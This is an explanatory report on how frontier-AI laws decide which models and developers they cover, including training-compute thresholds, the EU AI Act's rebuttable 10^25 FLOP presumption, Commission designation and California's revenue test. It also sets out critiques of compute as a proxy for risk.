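# How AI laws decide which frontier models and developers they cover: thresholds, rebuttable presumptions and designation

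## How a law decides which AI models and firms it covers

Several governments now place special duties on developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. Each of these laws needs a coverage rule, which defines the models or firms that the duties apply to. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI in general, has one for its most strictly regulated class of model. The US states of California, New York and Illinois have them in laws specifically about advanced AI. All of these rules start with a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They differ in what happens when a model exceeds the threshold and in whether an authority can cover a model below it.

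### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the term frontier AI for general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced systems". The models that fit this definition change as the technology advances. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, counted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the frontier models of March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

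A developer planning next year's model cannot tell whether such a definition will cover it. Legislators have therefore looked for a measurable quantity that tends to rise with capability, and have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation, such as an addition, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values.

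Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is easily confused with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI training that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running one A100 at that speed for a week yields about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand of these chips a year, and in practice more chips or more time, since chips rarely run at their full rated speed.

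For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first computes a prediction, using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, or another four per parameter.

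For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the European threshold and a little over a third of the 10^26 operations at which California's law begins to apply. Because the developer chooses both P and D in advance, it can estimate which thresholds a model will cross before paying for the training run.

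The formula covers only the main training run, not later stages of refinement, and in models that send each token through only some of their parameters, P should count only the parameters in use. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that there was no standardized way to measure training compute. The European Commission (2025) devoted an annex to the subject in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines use a much lower figure to decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The question of whether it belongs in the stricter class arises only at 10^25 FLOP.

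### Models or developers

A law usually defines its coverage by model or by the firm behind the model. The AI Act classifies models, and its strictest class is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (here, "systemic-risk model"). The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider with one systemic-risk model and ten small ones owes the stricter duties only for that one.

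California's law, SB 53, classifies developers, partly by how much computation they use to train a model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (roughly the American term for a general-purpose AI model) using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in annual gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

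A revenue threshold can treat developers of identical models differently. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under California's definitions, it is a frontier developer but is exempt from the duties that apply only to large ones. An established firm with revenue above the threshold would have those duties for an identical model, even though the model's dangers are the same. The threshold spares small firms compliance costs they may struggle to afford, a long-standing aim of thresholds in American law. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Fair Labor Standards Act, under which businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below the threshold for enterprise coverage and so avoid record-keeping duties.

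A revenue threshold can also miss a firm that spends heavily long before it sells much. Anthropic published a framework in June 2026 that would address this by counting research spending as well as revenue, and it later shared a draft federal bill based on the framework with members of Congress. As described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

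### Fixed thresholds, rebuttable presumptions and designation

After a law settles whether it applies to models or firms, it still needs a way to decide whether a particular model or firm is covered. Legislators have used thresholds, rebuttable presumptions and designation, which differ mainly in who has to prove what.

A fixed threshold is a number that decides by itself whether a law covers a model or developer, so the parties can dispute only the measurement. An authority that accuses a developer of ignoring its duties must show that the measured quantity exceeded the threshold, but it doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. Proving that a model is harmless or dangerous doesn't change whether the law applies.

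Under a rebuttable presumption, the law treats a fact as true once a trigger is met, unless the affected party shows otherwise. The AI Act uses one to identify systemic-risk models, which are those with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the second paragraph of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. Compute thus serves as evidence of capability, and the provider must produce evidence to rebut it. The Act does not presume that a model below 10^25 is harmless, and still classifies it as a systemic-risk model if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that it has high-impact capabilities.

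Designation is a decision by an authority that a particular model or firm is covered. The authority has to gather the evidence, apply the criteria in the law and justify the result. Article 51 of the EU AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The Commission has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, taking into account the criteria in an annex to the Act.

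The burden of proof matters more because no one can measure dangerous capabilities reliably. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and when evidence is thin, whoever bears the burden will often fail to meet it. Under a presumption, a model stays covered if its provider does nothing or cannot show that it is less capable than the frontier, whereas under designation it stays uncovered if the authority does nothing or cannot show the opposite. Two laws with the same underlying test could therefore cover quite different sets of models.

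### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A coverage rule can be over-inclusive, catching cases it should not, or under-inclusive, missing cases it should catch. When a rule relies on one number, reducing either error tends to increase the other. Heim and Koessler write that a low training-compute threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive, and that the risk that comes with any given amount of compute is highly uncertain.

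QwQ-32B, one of the frontier models on the Californian list, illustrates how under-inclusion can arise. It has about 32 billion parameters. By the formula above, a model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP only after training on some 52 trillion tokens, more than three times the 15 trillion in the earlier example. Unless its training was unusually long, the European presumption would not cover it, even though a group of experts named it as a frontier model. Over-inclusion tends to grow with time. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which means a tenfold increase in around twenty months. A threshold that only the most advanced models meet one year may cover fairly ordinary ones a few years later.

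How much either error matters depends on what coverage entails. If it means notifying an authority and testing the model, catching a harmless model wastes some money and staff time, and the tests should reveal the mistake. If it means a ban on release, the same mistake is far more serious. This is why Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to be an initial filter that singles out models for scrutiny. The results of that scrutiny would then determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

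A rebuttable presumption can correct over-inclusion because a provider can argue that it should not be covered, while designation lets an authority correct under-inclusion by adding models or firms below the threshold. A fixed threshold allows neither correction, so a badly set number can be fixed only by changing it for everyone.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists describe the choice between a number and an open criterion as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. A rule is typically more expensive to create because someone has to work out its content in advance. A standard tends to be more expensive to use, both for the people who must guess what it requires and for the court or agency that later applies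 it. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out how it applies to what they are planning.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) restates Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards, which depends on when the law's details are decided. The lawmaker decides the details of a rule when issuing it, while an adjudicator decides those of a standard when judging a case, after people have acted. How detailed the law is is a separate question. A statute with different compute thresholds for different kinds of model is more complex than a statute with one threshold, but it is just as much a rule.

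The theory gives mixed support for using a fixed number to decide which frontier models a law covers. The work of writing a rule is done once, so it is most worthwhile when the rule will apply to many cases. Few firms train frontier models, which weakens the case for a fixed number. Developers' need to plan is a stronger reason to use one. A developer commits large sums to a training run before the model exists, and at that stage it can estimate compute but can't test capabilities. Most of the work in writing a compute threshold is finding out whether a number such as 10^26 is right, since putting the number into a statute is easy. A legislature that skips this work will end up covering models it shouldn't or missing ones it should cover.

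A fixed threshold is a rule. A rebuttable presumption works as a rule when nobody contests a model's status, which makes it easy to apply, and as a standard when somebody does, which takes more work. Designation under broad criteria resembles a standard, but a provider learns of its designation before it has to carry out the resulting duties. A driver required to keep to a reasonable speed, by contrast, may learn only in court that a speed was unreasonable.

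Schuett and colleagues, writing about the content of safety duties rather than coverage, treat the choice between specific rules and broad principles as a spectrum. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and becoming more specific as knowledge improves. Legislators deciding coverage have mostly started with specific numerical thresholds.

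### Executive Order 14110

The 10^26 figure entered American law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the federal government about their work, including their training plans, how they protected finished models from theft, and their safety test results. It defined these models mainly in words, as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It left the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim numbers.

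The order's main reporting threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, so it covered specialised models far too small to reach the main one. Both thresholds counted integer operations (calculations on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, whereas the AI Act's presumption counts only floating-point operations. The order also required reporting of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that speed, running at its theoretical maximum, would need under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

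Schuett and colleagues described the order as imposing reporting requirements on systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House order *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It therefore did not last long enough to show how its thresholds would work as models reached them.

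The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended. California adopted it in its definition of a frontier developer, and so did the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that the bill was still being rewritten and that its sponsors now planned to let more protective state laws remain in force.

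The AI Act combines a rebuttable presumption at 10^25 FLOP with designation by the Commission. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws enacted in three states, California, New York and Illinois, which all use fixed thresholds of compute and revenue.

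## Training compute as a stand-in for capability and risk

Thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations make sense only if training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do and what harm it might cause. Heim and Koessler made the first full case that it is. Their main premises are that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, that measuring it costs almost nothing, and that large training runs are so expensive that a high threshold singles out well-funded developers. Critics have mostly disputed the first premise, and they have new evidence from models released since 2024.

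### From compute to risk

Heim and Koessler link compute to risk in three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and because organisations rely on them more heavily, so failures matter more.

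The evidence is best for the first step, from compute to loss. Researchers have found regular relationships between the two, called scaling laws, that let developers predict roughly how much a larger run will reduce the loss. The second step, from loss to capability, is less regular. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and on others performance has seemed to jump suddenly. The third step, from capability to risk, depends on much besides the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack.

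The correlation between compute and risk can be much weaker than the correlation at each step between them. Suppose each of the three steps has a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The real figures are unknown, but Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

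Compute is a better guide to capability than to risk. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates it from scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. Epoch's check of this method also tests how closely compute tracks capability. It hid the known compute of some models and estimated it using data from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly accurate for a quantity that varies a thousandfold and more between models, but too imprecise to sort models near a threshold. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch's estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

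### Small models that outperform large ones

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds will probably fail. Much of the evidence comes from small models. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes these gains to better training data and better techniques, including distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs.

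These comparisons are weaker than they look because they count parameters rather than compute. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, while one with 176 billion parameters and half a trillion tokens uses 5.3 × 10^23. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have been trained with more compute. The leaderboard evidence also comes from models well below the legal thresholds, since a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 128 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

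Hooker also objects that a compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. Hooker found no justification for the choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations in the policies that use them. The lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order, 10^23 operations, was no better justified. A model called xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much compute, and Hooker saw no clear sign that it or similar models were more dangerous than their predecessors.

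Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect measure, but say Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. Training compute can be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is and still be useful for deciding which models to examine. Its usefulness for that purpose depends mainly on whether frontier models are also the ones trained with the most compute.

### GPT-5 and post-training

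For several years, the most capable language models were also the ones trained with the most compute, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the thresholds partly on that ground. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably broke the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times more compute than the last. GPT-5's main training run would have needed 10^27 FLOP to keep to that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

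Developers divide training compute between pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, and post-training, which refines the model afterward. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training can use the new methods to cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance. Epoch calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varies with the benchmark.

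California's threshold of 10^26 operations is also ten times the European threshold of 10^25. If the estimate is right, a model that would once have needed just over 10^26 operations to train can now be trained with just over 10^25.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern in which the models with the most training compute were often not the best ones. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

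Epoch expected this to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and further progress would then require bigger training budgets again. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index of AI capabilities in September 2026. However, there seems to be no documented public estimate of its training compute to check the prediction against.

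### Algorithmic efficiency

Reasoning methods are a recent example of a much older trend in which developers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. A fixed number of operations therefore yields more capability each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012 (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). This is equivalent to efficiency improving by a factor of 2.8 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

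Suppose efficiency triples every year. What took 10^25 operations in 2023 then takes, three years later:

10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 operations

The figure is about 1.7 × 10^24 at the slow end of the range and about 7 × 10^22 at the fast end. All three figures are far below the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. The lowest is also below 10^23, the level the European Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

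Whether this is a problem depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If the capabilities of 2023's best models were dangerous in themselves, a threshold of 10^25 is now too high and should be lowered, because it misses many models that have those capabilities. If the aim is to cover the most advanced models of the day, as the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities implies, a model that only matches the 2023 frontier should be outside the strictest class. The same threshold is then becoming too low, because training runs of that size are now common.

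Heim and Koessler distinguish efficiency gains from evasion. With a given set of methods, a developer who cuts training compute to stay under a threshold gets a less capable model. That makes compute harder to game than a benchmark score, which a developer might lower without making the model much less useful. However, as methods become more efficient, all developers can train more capable models below the threshold.

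Capabilities also spread quickly from the leading developers to others. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored as high on its cyber index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Larger training runs may explain some of that catching up, so the lag isn't a direct measure of efficiency. Still, it suggests that a threshold set to catch only the first model with a dangerous ability would give regulators only months before other developers caught up.

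### Computation at the time of use

A model also performs operations every time someone uses it, and none of these count towards a training threshold. Using more operations to produce an answer can improve the results considerably. The model can write out intermediate steps before it answers (chain-of-thought reasoning), or it can produce many answers from which a person or program picks the best.

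Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of ten. If it makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. When success is easy to recognise, as with attack software that either works or doesn't, repeated attempts make an unreliable ability fairly dependable without further training. The real gain is usually smaller, though, because attempts at the same problem tend to fail for the same reasons.

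Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations and then enhanced would perform like an unenhanced one trained with 2 × 10^26. Hooker cites some of the same research as evidence that thresholds fail to reflect much of what a model can do. Hooker adds that users can now give some models whole books along with a question, and worries that they could supply sensitive biological data the same way.

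*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists computation at the time of use and distillation among the main reasons compute thresholds are becoming less effective. A distilled model gets part of its ability from the larger model's training run. Whether a law should also count the operations used in that run is a separate question.

Epoch doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because extra computation at the time of use raises those scores. The error of 2.2 in its estimates therefore applies only to the older, non-reasoning kind of model.

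### Measurement and cost

The premises about measurement have held up better. Heim and Koessler point out that developers who estimate compute before training can take precautions during training as well as after it. A developer that expects to cross a threshold can strengthen its cybersecurity before there is a valuable model to steal.

The growth of post-training makes early estimates of training compute somewhat less certain, because a developer may extend that stage if the results are good. Compute is also easy to measure only with access to the developer's records. Outsiders have to estimate it from reported chip numbers, training times and benchmark scores.

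The fourth premise, that compute identifies well-funded developers, is becoming less reliable at the lower threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments and using what they call an optimistic price for renting chips. They also report that the amount of computation AI chips provide per dollar had been doubling every 2.1 years. If that continues, three years later a 10^25 run would cost about $2.6 million, which many start-ups could afford, while a 10^26 run would still cost about $26 million.

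The final training run can also be a small part of the compute a leading developer uses. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A smaller firm that copies published methods can skip many of those experiments, so two developers with very different resources may train models with similar amounts of compute.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute only as an initial filter, because less should depend on a measure when it is crude. Compute could still justify some precautions, as long as the developer can drop them if later tests show they are unnecessary.

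Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, apply the same reasoning to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model. Ideally, these decisions would rest on an estimate of the risk itself. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for this, so they recommend relying mainly on tests of what a model can do and using compute only to identify the models that need testing.

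*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues for attaching light duties, such as registration, to compute thresholds. It argues that compute and cost may be "the only tenable proxy available" until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves.

This is a good defence against the objection of over-inclusion, but it is much less effective against under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the tests that would reveal the danger. Reasoning models trained with less compute, distillation and computation at the time of use all add to under-inclusion. Compute is therefore a safer first filter if the law has another way to cover models below the threshold.

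### How many models exceed the thresholds

A first filter also has to leave regulators with a manageable number of models. Epoch AI's latest count, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, and even well-known models are hard to place. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but a note in the same list describes its scale as comparable to that of Grok-3, whose estimate is about seven times as high.

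Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed compute thresholds through the end of 2028. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the expected size of the largest training run and compares conservative, median and aggressive scenarios.

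| Source | Point in time | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | Mid-2025 | 33, and 22 uncertain | 2, one of them speculative |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2027 | not given | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (90% interval: 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval: 45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, forecast | 2030 | not given | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

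The forecasts don't directly show how many models will be regulated. Both use a database of notable models that omits many smaller ones, and Epoch counts all versions built on one training run as a single model. Kumar and Manning warn that their figures include models that may never be offered in the EU and exclude modified versions that the law might cover separately. They also expect the number of new models above a fixed threshold to grow each year. However, in their median forecast, the number trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date stays at about 14 to 16 a year, which matters for any decision to raise the thresholds.

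Both forecasts predate GPT-5. If developers keep favouring smaller models with more post-training, fewer models will cross the thresholds than either forecast suggests. There was little sign of this in Europe by April 2026, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

The public can't tell how many models are now above either threshold. In late November 2026, Epoch's list still contained no models released that year, and there appear to be no documented public estimates of training compute for the year's closed frontier models, although their developers can calculate the figures.

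## The EU's 10^25 presumption and how a provider can rebut it

Outsiders can only estimate the training compute of most closed models, so the AI Act makes providers report it. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, and may argue at the same time that the model doesn't belong in the strictest class. Articles 51 and 52 of the Act set out the procedure, and the amendments of July 2026 left both unchanged. Most of the practical detail comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

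### From compute to classification

Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities (paragraph 2). Models with these capabilities fall into the strictest class, models with systemic risk (paragraph 1(a)).

Article 3(65) separately defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build products on it.

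A provider can therefore challenge the presumption on two grounds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may argue either that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, or that the model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons".

### Notifying the Commission

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider at most two weeks to notify after the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that it will. The early deadline relies on developers being able to estimate compute in advance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*. The recital adds that early notice matters most for open-source models, because safeguards are harder to apply after release.

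The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* move the notification date even earlier. Under them, a provider should estimate the model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins, and notify within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider with a lower estimate must keep monitoring compute throughout the model's development, since later training may push the total over the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider reached it. Providers file it through EU SEND, a secure platform.

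Article 52(1), read literally, requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But in its guidelines, the Commission treats compute as the only trigger for notification until it adds other criteria, with a separate compute threshold for modified models. Suppose a model matches the most advanced models after training with only 5 × 10^24 operations. It has high-impact capabilities, so its provider must meet the stricter duties, but on this reading the provider does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission would have to discover the model itself and could then designate it.

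### The burden and standard of proof

Article 52(2) lets the provider submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated its case, Article 52(3) requires the European Commission to reject them, so doubt counts against the provider. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that the provider bears the burden of producing evidence against the presumption.

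Under the guidelines, the arguments must also "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word does not appear in Article 52, though the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, uses it for a similar purpose. It may make the presumption harder to rebut. Good evidence that a model is probably somewhat behind the leaders would make an argument well substantiated, but might not manifestly call the presumption into question. A provider that lost on this point could ask the EU courts whether the Commission was entitled to set the stricter test.

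The Commission accepts actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. A provider can forecast a model's results by training smaller models and extrapolating from how their scores vary with compute. The Commission also strongly advises providers to submit any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, including its number of parameters, how they selected the training data, which tools it will use and how much text it can process at once. It considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider starts with a better chance of rebutting the presumption for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 3 × 10^26.

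Rebutting the presumption is harder for a provider that notifies before training, because it has no finished model to test and is expected under Article 52(2) to submit its arguments with the notification. It may be able to add test results when it responds to a draft rejection, but the guidelines do not specify how much weight late evidence will carry.

The date of comparison is also a difficulty. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". A provider might plan to release a model in a year that equals today's leading models, expecting the leaders to be well ahead by then. If the Commission applies its guidelines literally, it will compare the planned model's forecast capabilities with today's leading models and reject the argument that the model will not be among the most advanced.

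### The decision and its effects

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision.

Delay mostly hurts the provider, because its duties continue while it contests the classification. It must still evaluate the model, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

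If the Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms that the duties applied from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but any breach committed while the case was pending still counts.

Acceptance is also provisional. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the Act's broader criteria.

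### A fixed number and a moving frontier

A fixed amount of training compute triggers the presumption, but the capabilities it presumes are defined relative to the most advanced models. The guidelines state that the required level will change over time. As the most advanced models improve, a model trained with a given amount of compute is less likely to be among them, so the presumption is less likely to be true.

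The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to compliance. The drafters of its safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would owe the systemic-risk duties, because the definition refers to the most advanced models. They thought the threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above it.

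The AI Act provides for a provider to rebut the presumption only "exceptionally". When nearly every model above 10^25 was at the frontier, successful rebuttals would have been rare. If most models above the threshold now trail the leaders, most of their providers should be able to rebut the presumption, and successful rebuttals would become normal. The Commission could accept many rebuttals, or it could read "most advanced" broadly enough to include models some distance behind the leaders. Raising the threshold would make both unnecessary.

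A broad reading would need a way to measure how far a model is from the most advanced ones. *A proposal to identify high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models*, a study by Marius Hobbhahn for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests combining scores from a diverse set of benchmarks using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many related scores into one or a few numbers. This would put models on a common scale, but someone would still have to decide how far below the top score a model stops matching the leaders, because the Act gives no figure.

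Older models raise a different problem because, on the wording of the definition, a model can lose its high-impact capabilities as newer models overtake it. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might be among the best in the world when its provider notifies the Commission, so the provider has no grounds to contest the classification and doesn't try. Two years later, the model might still be on sale but be several generations behind and no longer match the most advanced models.

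A model can lose its classification because others have improved, although its own risks and uses have not changed. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this the "moving target problem". They regard it as a flaw in the definition, since an older model can still do widespread harm. The counterargument is that an older model adds less to the total risk when newer ones are available to anyone who wants to misuse them. That argument is weaker for risks that come from a model's own failures, such as systematic errors in a product that millions of people use.

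Whichever view is right, the provider has no clear way to get its model out of the class. The model's training compute never falls, so the presumption continues to apply. Article 52(2) allows the provider to submit arguments with its notification, but that stage is long past. Article 52(5) allows requests for reassessment, but only for models that the Commission has designated, not for those classified through the presumption. The provider could tell the Commission that the model no longer qualifies, but neither Article 52 nor the guidelines contain a procedure for this.

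### A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A hypothetical case shows how the procedure would work for a model that is behind from the start. A company plans a language model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual formula, its main training run will take

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, a leading model of early 2025, is about 38 times as high. Trials with smaller models suggest that the new model will solve about 45% of the problems on a demanding coding benchmark, give or take 5 percentage points. The best models on the market solve 85%, and the gap is similar on other benchmarks.

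The company settles its plan on 1 March, so it has until 15 March to notify the Commission. It sends its compute estimate and the calculation behind it. To argue that the model will not have high-impact capabilities, it also sends its forecasts, the trial results they are based on and a description of the model's design.

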